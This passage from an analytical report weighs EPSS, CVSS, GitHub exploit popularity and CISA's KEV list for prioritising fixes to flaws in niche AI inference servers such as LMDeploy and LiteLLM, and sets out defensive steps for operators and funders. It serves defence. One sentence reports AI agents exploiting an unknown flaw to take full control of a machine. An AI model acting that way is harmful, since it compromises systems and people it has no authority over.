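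The first attacks were already public knowledge by late May, so the high scores from that time didn't predict them. CISA had also listed the marimo and LiteLLM flaws, and a listing can raise a score. LMDeploy had the fewest stars of the three and the lowest score, which would fit with EPSS underrating rare products. But the score could also be low because CISA hadn't listed LMDeploy's flaw, or because the flaw gives an attacker less control.

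LMDeploy's score then jumped from 8.0% to 45.3% on 15 June, the day EPSS version 5 started, according to Martinuz and Ceravolo's *Ties at the Top* (2026). cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows an unrelated flaw rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on the same date. The new model is therefore a much likelier cause than new attacks, although cvelogic interprets LMDeploy's jump as "growing attacker interest". A team that fixed only flaws scoring above 10% would have ignored the LMDeploy flaw on 14 June and started fixing it the next day.

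### Did exploited flaws score high before CISA listed them?

In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then on CISA's list, using scores from the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024. They discarded any scores dated after a flaw was listed. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had reached 0.5, and 102 (8.3%) had reached 0.9. Another 275 (22.4%) had no score before they were listed. Excluding those 275, the share that reached 0.5 rises to about 26%.

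Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS often fails to flag exploited flaws in advance. That is true if a flaw is flagged only when its score reaches 0.5, but there is no reason within EPSS to use that threshold. If 1,000 flaws each score 0.05, meaning a 5% chance of exploitation within the month, and attackers exploit 50 of them in that time, the scores are accurate even though they are all far below 0.5.

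The test also included no unexploited flaws, so it can't show how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause or whether exploited flaws ranked above the rest. A flaw that scored 0.2 might still have ranked in the top few percent. Monthly sampling misses any flaw that received its first score and its CISA listing between two sampling dates.

The study compared EPSS with CVSS, the usual severity score out of ten, on 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024, 13 of which were on CISA's list. Twelve of the 13 had CVSS scores of 7 or more, while nine had EPSS scores below 0.1 and three had no EPSS score. But more than half of the 600 flaws were in the top three CVSS score bands, so choosing flaws by high CVSS score would have raised many false alarms.

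### CVSS and EPSS with the same budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed each CVE's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by each of the two systems, and counted how many of the selected CVEs CISA listed in the following 180 days. They left out CVEs that CISA had already listed by day 30.

| CVEs published | Flaws selected by each system | Later listed by CISA | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS | Possible range for CVSS |
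|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

CVSS has a range because many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8, but only 1,678 of them could be selected. Martinuz and Ceravolo selected the ones published earliest, and a different tie-breaking rule would have changed the result.

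EPSS did better than CVSS in 2025, regardless of how ties were broken. It found 14 of the later listings that CVSS missed, while missing three that CVSS found. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time, assuming the cases are independent. The early 2026 result is inconclusive because there were only 11 listings and the systems differed by one.

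Choosing flaws at random would find about two of the 40, so EPSS did eight times better than chance. But the two systems together missed 21 of the 40, and a team would have had to look at about 120 EPSS selections for each one that CISA later listed.

The 30-day wait removes many of the most urgent cases. By day 30, CISA had already listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group, and it listed 40 more later. This method would have excluded both Marimo's flaw, which CISA listed two weeks after its CVE record appeared, and LiteLLM's, which it listed on the same day as its record. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores from day seven instead, EPSS found 23 of 60 later listings in the 2025 group and CVSS found 14.

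We can learn little about rare products from the test, because it gives neither system credit for predicting attacks that CISA never lists. It also used only EPSS version 4. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security, which helps develop EPSS, reports that version 5 ranked exploited flaws better in its own tests. On the same May 2026 data, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, where random guessing gives about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

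### Stars for the exploit instead of the product

GitHub stars may be more informative when people give them to an exploit. Akhoundali and colleagues' GitHub Popularity Metric (GPM) counts the people who create, star or fork (make their own copy of) a repository about a particular CVE. Each person counts once per CVE, so if one person posts an exploit, 30 others star it and five of those 30 also fork it, the GPM is 31.

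The researchers searched GitHub for repositories that mention a CVE number and kept the 19,024 that name only one, which together cover 7,978 CVEs. One researcher checked 200 of these repositories by hand and found few irrelevant ones, but counted scanners, patches and repositories without working code as relevant. The GPM therefore measures interest in a flaw and doesn't establish that a working exploit exists.

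To test it, they combined the CISA and VulnCheck lists with a few exploited flaws from AlienVault, for a total of 4,610. The table uses their counts from February 2026.

| Interest on GitHub | CVEs | Known to be exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repository | about 308,000 | 3,212 | 1% |
| 1 to 11 people | 5,966 | 525 | 9% |
| 12 or more people | 2,012 | 873 | 43% |

A threshold of 12 best balanced false alarms against missed flaws. Flaws with a repository above that threshold were almost five times as likely to be on an exploited list as flaws with a less popular one. But the 873 exploited flaws above the threshold are only 19% of all exploited flaws, because 70% had no repository. The reported F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was about 0.51, but it leaves out exploited flaws with no repository. Including them would roughly halve it.

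Some of the interest may have come after the attacks. Akhoundali and colleagues checked whether a CISA listing makes an exploit more popular and found that interest usually peaks before the listing. For 412 listed flaws, the busiest 30 days before the listing had an average of 176 stars, forks and new repositories, compared with 14 for the busiest 30 days afterwards. The researchers conclude that the metric is "predictive rather than reactive". But attacks also begin before CISA lists a flaw, so news of an attack could still draw people to the exploit. The test also left out flaws that attracted no interest shortly before their listing.

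This kind of count could be more useful for niche projects than a product's own stars. LMDeploy had its 7,798 stars before anyone knew about the flaw, so they reflect the program's popularity. If a dozen people took an interest in an exploit for it, that would be evidence about the flaw itself. Product popularity probably still affects the count, because more people write and star exploits for famous software. Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java toolkit, had a GPM of 600 before its CVE record was public. Akhoundali and colleagues didn't adjust for the popularity of the affected product, so nobody knows how well the threshold of 12 works for small projects.

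EPSS version 5 includes a modified GPM that adds up stars, forks and watches without checking whether they come from different people. One person can count several times, which makes the figure easier to inflate. GitHub has since stopped showing which users starred a repository, so researchers can't calculate the original GPM for new data. Version 5 also uses a better method to detect exploit code, and Empirical Security doesn't say how much each change contributed to the higher score.

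### When no exploit is public

Sysdig found no public exploit code when attackers first tried to exploit the marimo, LMDeploy and Langflow flaws. If Sysdig is right, the GPM for all three would have been zero then, the same as for hundreds of thousands of flaws that attackers ignore.

Public exploits now appear sooner. In 2025 the median gap between a CVE's publication and its first GitHub exploit was one day, down from six in 2023 and 2024. This median covers only flaws that get an exploit repository, and an exploit published after one day would still have come too late to warn of the attack on marimo.

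Public exploit code for LMDeploy may never have appeared. cvelogic's page warns that public exploits are available, but the warning relies on a tag that the US vulnerability database applies only to LMDeploy's own advisory. The tag is reasonable because the advisory contains the vulnerable code, but an advisory isn't an exploit repository and would add nothing to the GPM.

One advantage of the GPM over EPSS is that it can count interest in a flaw whose CVE number is reserved but not yet published. Akhoundali and colleagues found 1,603 CVEs with a GitHub exploit at least a day before the CVE's publication. For the LiteLLM flaw, a popular exploit could have alerted defenders during the 13 days between reservation and publication. Adding the GPM to EPSS doesn't provide that early warning, because EPSS scores a flaw only after its CVE record is published.

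An attacker who builds an exploit from an advisory and keeps it private leaves nothing on GitHub to count. If AI makes such exploits easier to build, as Sysdig argues, more first attacks will come before any public exploit, and the GPM will miss more of them.

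## How should security work on niche serving projects be prioritised?

How to prioritise this work depends on whose losses count. An operator mainly wants to protect its own server, so a tool's popularity may not matter to it at all. A maintainer has to think of everyone who runs the project. A funder or government chooses between projects and should care about total harm, so popularity matters a great deal.

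### One server or all of them

Suppose two inference servers have equally serious flaws. People run 1,000 copies of one and 100,000 of the other, all exposed to the internet. Each unpatched copy has a 2% chance of a break-in during the month after the advisory, and a break-in costs its operator $50,000. These figures are invented.

An operator of either tool who waits a month to update has an expected loss of $1,000 (a 2% chance of losing $50,000). If updating today costs an extra $300 in staff time and disruption, both operators should do it. If nobody updated, users of the small tool would suffer 20 break-ins and lose $1 million, while users of the popular one would suffer 2,000 break-ins and lose $100 million. The total harm is 100 times greater for the popular tool, but each operator's expected loss is the same.

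The operator should care about popularity only if it affects the odds that each server is attacked. The table keeps the same numbers of copies and varies those odds.

| Assumption | Chance of a break-in per server (small / popular) | Total break-ins (small / popular) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 2% / 2% | 20 / 2,000 |
| Odds 25 times as high for the popular tool | 0.08% / 2% | 0.8 / 2,000 |
| Attackers break into 100 servers of each tool | 10% / 0.1% | 100 / 100 |

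In the second row, the small tool's operator has an expected loss of only $40 and can wait to update. Updating today is worth spending $300 on whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.6%, so popularity changes the decision only if the small tool's chance of a break-in is less than about a third of the popular tool's.

In the third row, the small tool's operator is 100 times as likely to suffer a break-in, which reverses the usual advice. That could happen if attackers work by hand and don't have time to attack every target. It is less likely if the attacks are automated.

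Nobody has measured which row is most accurate. The cost of a break-in may also vary more between operators than the odds do. If a server holds no credentials and a break-in would cost $5,000, a 2% chance of one gives an expected loss of $100, and the update can wait. An operator can check what its own server has access to, which is more useful than a star count.

### The LMDeploy flaw under federal deadlines

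CISA's directive BOD 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies, didn't exist when an attacker tried to exploit LMDeploy's SSRF flaw in April 2026. Applying it to that flaw shows how much the deadline depends on a KEV entry. According to the flaw's CVE record, MITRE's *LMDeploy Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026), CISA judged about ten hours before the first attack that attackers could automate exploitation and would gain partial control. The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's guide to the directive.

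| Server | Flaw not listed | Flaw listed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed | 60 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, if the impact were total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Not exposed, if the impact were total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |

With CISA's ratings, a listing would cut the deadline for an exposed server from 14 days to three. Neither deadline would have stopped the first attacker, who arrived within a day of GitHub's main advisory, but the 11-day difference could still matter. In the marimo case, Clark counted hundreds of exploit events three to six days after the advisory. An operator with a 14-day deadline could have left a vulnerable server online through all of them.

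The impact rating can matter as much as the listing. CISA's "partial" rating fits the flaw's effect on LMDeploy itself. But Sysdig points out that GPU servers often have broad cloud permissions, so one successful request for credentials could compromise the whole cloud account. An operator with such a server could reasonably treat the impact as total and fix an unlisted flaw within three days. Operators will often have to make these judgements themselves, since Garrity found in June that CISA had rated fewer than half of all CVEs.

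Taking the server off the public internet also extends the deadline from 14 days to 60 if the flaw isn't listed. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that this can give operators more time to fix 76.7% of a machine's flaws. Under CERT/CC's table, every unlisted flaw would get more time, so Tenable may have counted only those that could then wait for the next upgrade.

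The directive has two gaps that matter for niche tools. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch. The alert also calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns against treating them as a schedule for every organisation.

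### Starting with the KEV list

A team of one or two people can't study every advisory for every tool, so the KEV list is a sensible place to start. CISA requires evidence of exploitation, so the list raises few false alarms. CISA added only about 16 flaws in AI serving tools and related software in the first eleven months of 2026, so even a team that ran all of those tools would have had one or two urgent fixes a month. A team choosing flaws by EPSS score would face far more false alarms.

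It is a mistake to delay fixing a flaw because it isn't on CISA's list. GPUStack's advisory came out on 31 July 2026, according to Cornelißen, and CISA listed the flaw on 9 November, 101 days later. Attackers may not have used it for much of that time, but an operator waiting for CISA had no way to know whether they had.

The KEV list can also help with dependencies, the packages that a program needs to run. *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026) describes a tool that reads the file where a project records the exact version of each package. The tool matches those versions against known flaws and the KEV list, then calculates the smallest set of upgrades that fixes every flaw with a known fix. It puts upgrades for flaws on the KEV list first.

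Omondi tested KEVGraph on 924 JavaScript projects with a total of 1,046 known flaws, five of which were on the KEV list. KEVGraph's plan fixed all five in the first four of its 417 upgrades. A plan ordered by severity fixed the first at step 18 and the last at step 251.

That result is partly circular, because Omondi scored the plans on how early they fixed listed flaws, and KEVGraph uses the same list to set its order. A plan ordered by EPSS scored almost as well, at 0.989 out of 1 against KEVGraph's 0.997. The test doesn't show whether either plan would prevent more break-ins.

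The list is even less useful for prioritising fixes in Python, the language of many AI serving tools. In 300 Python projects, Omondi found 818 fixable flaws, one of which was on the list. A plan that puts KEV-listed flaws first would start with that one, but the list wouldn't help order the rest of the 99 upgrades.

Even so, a single entry can be valuable when it concerns a shared component such as Starlette. An operator who searched the list only for the name of their inference server would have missed that entry, but checking the server's dependencies would have found it. The flaw's moderate severity score would also have given it a low priority if the operator had ranked flaws by severity.

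### What operators should do first

The order below for building defences puts patching last because the earlier steps also protect against flaws that nobody has announced or fixed yet. If a critical advisory for an exposed server arrives before those steps are finished, the operator should install the fix that day.

The first step is to inventory the servers, since nobody can protect a server they don't know about. Sysdig warns that teams often set up model servers without the usual security review. The inventory should include components such as LMCache and Starlette, and show what each server can reach and which credentials it holds. Federal agencies have an extra reason to keep an inventory because, according to Automox, which sells patching software, CISA treats a machine as exposed unless the agency can prove otherwise.

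The next step is to take every server that doesn't need to be public off the internet. All recorded attacks on decoys began with a stranger connecting directly, so this would have stopped them. Real servers can still be attacked indirectly, though. For example, if a public chat page forwards visitors' image links to a private LMDeploy server, a visitor can exploit the SSRF flaw through the page.

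Servers that have to stay reachable need a login, preferably one that a separate program checks. A login on a proxy in front of marimo would have stopped its attackers, but marimo's own password would not have, because the terminal skipped the login check. The proxy itself has to check who visitors are, as the GPUStack flaw showed. Operators also need to replace default keys, since Wiz saw attackers use LiteLLM gateways that still had the default master key, sk-1234.

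After that, operators should limit what an intruder can do from inside. On Amazon's cloud, a server can get temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal address. The older version answers a simple request, the only kind LMDeploy's image loader could send. The newer version, IMDSv2, first requires a token, which the caller has to obtain with a different type of request. According to Sysdig, requiring IMDSv2 has the highest return of any measure against flaws of this kind.

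Limits on outbound traffic would have interrupted several other attacks. The cryptocurrency miner on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys came from an outside address, and one of the flaws in Zenity's data made LiteLLM send its keys to the attacker's server. Restricting the gateway to connections with its model providers would have blocked both. But the miner's installer could also return command output in its reply to the attacker's request, which an outbound limit wouldn't block. Neither outbound limits nor IMDSv2 would have protected the cloud keys that the marimo attacker read from a file, though narrow permissions would have made such keys less useful.

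Operators should then get advisories straight from each project. For LMDeploy, that would have given them three more days' warning than GitHub's main page did. An operator with ten tools has only ten project pages to follow. Secondary databases can also be wrong. GitLab's entry for the LMDeploy flaw lists no available solution, although version 0.12.3 fixes it.

Patching is still essential, but it often comes late. Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, puts the median time to fully fix a vulnerability at 43 days. Sometimes, as with PraisonAI, no patch is available when the first probe arrives. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports another case, in which AI agents used a previously unknown flaw to get full control of a machine. Sysdig suggests that LMDeploy operators who can't update yet turn off the vision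 models or use a proxy to remove image links from requests.

The attacker on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy sent ten requests, so it is possible to work out which of them each step would have stopped.

| Step | Requests stopped |
|---|---|
| Removing the server from the internet, or putting a login in front of it | all 10 |
| Updating to version 0.12.3 | 5, all to internal addresses |
| Requiring IMDSv2 | 1, for cloud credentials |
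| Limiting outbound traffic | 1, to an outside address |

IMDSv2 would have stopped only one request, but that request could have given the attacker access to the operator's cloud account. The update would not have stopped the attacker from trying to disconnect machines in a cluster, because that function required no login by default and was separate from the SSRF flaw.

An operator who finds that an old version was exposed should also replace its credentials.

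### How much should an advisory reveal?

Sysdig argues that a detailed advisory helps attackers write an exploit, but the same detail also helps defenders. An operator who knows that the flaw is in the image loader can tell whether their server is affected, and can remove image links if they can't update. Security companies can write rules that detect the attack. An advisory that said only "update to 0.12.3" would allow none of this, and some operators would probably delay updating because they wouldn't know what the update was for.

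Withholding the detail might not slow attackers much, either. LMDeploy is open source, and its CVE record links to the change that fixed the flaw, so anyone could compare the old and new code. That takes some skill, but less with AI, so AI weakens the case for vague advisories even if it also makes detailed ones more dangerous.

A reasonable compromise is to immediately publish the affected versions, the settings that make a server vulnerable and a temporary workaround, but hold back sample code or a working attack for about a week. The delay would help only operators who update within that week. No one seems to have tested whether attackers take longer to exploit flaws with shorter advisories, although Segal and colleagues' advisory data might allow a comparison.

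The timing of disclosure is easier to improve. Wiz's vulnerability database dates the first report of the LMDeploy flaw to 4 February. MITRE's record shows that GitHub reserved a CVE number on 23 March but didn't publish the record until 20 April, two days after the project's advisory. The advisory came out on a Saturday, when many operators would have been away. Since the number had been ready for almost four weeks, the project could have arranged for the advisory and the CVE record to appear together on a working day. That would have shortened the time attackers had to use the advisory before scanners and EPSS received the information.

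Safe defaults protect people who never read advisories. GPUStack could have treated local requests like any other request unless the operator chose otherwise. SGLang's installation examples could set the server to accept connections only from its own machine and explain how to allow other connections safely.

Safer defaults also protect against future flaws. If a change in defaults cut the share of exposed copies from 20% to 5%, it would prevent about three-quarters of the break-ins by strangers for each new flaw, assuming exposed copies were all about equally likely to be broken into. The change would inconvenience new users somewhat, which may explain why small projects competing for attention avoid it.

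### Do funding criteria leave out niche AI projects?

The *criticality score* from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, rates a project's importance to other software from 0 to 1. It combines ten measures, of which the numbers of contributors and dependents have the most weight, at two each. Age, commits, comments and the number of organisations involved have a weight of one each. Recent releases and two measures of activity on reported issues have a weight of half each. Time since the last update has a weight of minus one, so a neglected project scores lower.

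For each measure, the formula multiplies the weight by log(1 + *S*) ÷ log(1 + max(*S*, *T*)), where *S* is the project's value for that measure and *T* is a fixed threshold. It then adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights, 8.5. Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* divides by 9.5 in its worked example and gets 0.841, but the weights it lists add up to 8.5, and dividing by that gives 0.941.

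Stars don't enter this formula, although the Linux Foundation's description mentions them as an input. They can still affect which projects get a score, because OpenSSF's software for collecting projects has a setting for the minimum number of stars.

The number of dependents is a weak measure of how widely an inference server is used. OpenSSF counts dependents by looking for mentions of a project in commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. Like a search for imports in public code, this can miss companies that start a server from the command line, and OpenSSF (2022) acknowledges that the count covers only open-source dependents. Going from 10 contributors to 1,000 also adds about 0.12 to a project's score, even though the project with 10 is more likely to have nobody free to fix a flaw.

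Logarithms also shrink differences in popularity. Raising the number of dependents from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about 0.08 to the score, although in the earlier example a hundredfold difference in copies multiplied total harm by 100. If a funder divided its money in proportion to the scores, small projects would receive more than their popularity suggests. But if it funded only projects above a cutoff, a 0.08 difference could exclude a small project. The Linux Foundation plans to cover the top 10,000 projects and says the scores help guide funding and security reviews.

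The Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. OpenSSF and its partner Alpha-Omega manage the money. In 2022, OpenSSF said Alpha-Omega used the criticality score and Census II, a study of the open-source packages in companies' software, as a starting point. OpenSSF also noted that Census II's data favoured older projects, which would work against inference servers written in the past few years.

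GitHub runs a separate fund. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that the fund's third round paid $670,000 to 67 projects, and that 138 projects had taken part in all. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* lists Ollama among the earlier recipients. Ollama's maintainers used the programme to examine how someone might attack each part of the system. The fourth round offers each project $10,000, cloud credits and three weeks of security training, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, which invites maintainers to apply. A small project can therefore ask for help without a high criticality score, but its maintainers need the time to apply and take part.

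Funders are often right to start with popular projects. In the equal-odds example, a $10,000 grant does more good at the small tool only if the percentage reduction in risk there is more than 100 times the reduction at the popular one. That could happen if the popular tool has already had several audits and the small one has had none. The grant might then prevent 20% of break-ins at the small tool but only 0.1% at the popular one.

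Funders can also pay to fix a mistake that many projects share, instead of choosing between projects. Oligo found the same unsafe use of pickle in several inference engines, so one team could search for it in dozens of small projects and offer each a fix. If 100 tools had 1,000 exposed copies each, fixing them all would protect as many servers as fixing the popular tool in the example. The grant would have to cover time to review and release the fixes, because a small project may have no one to do it.
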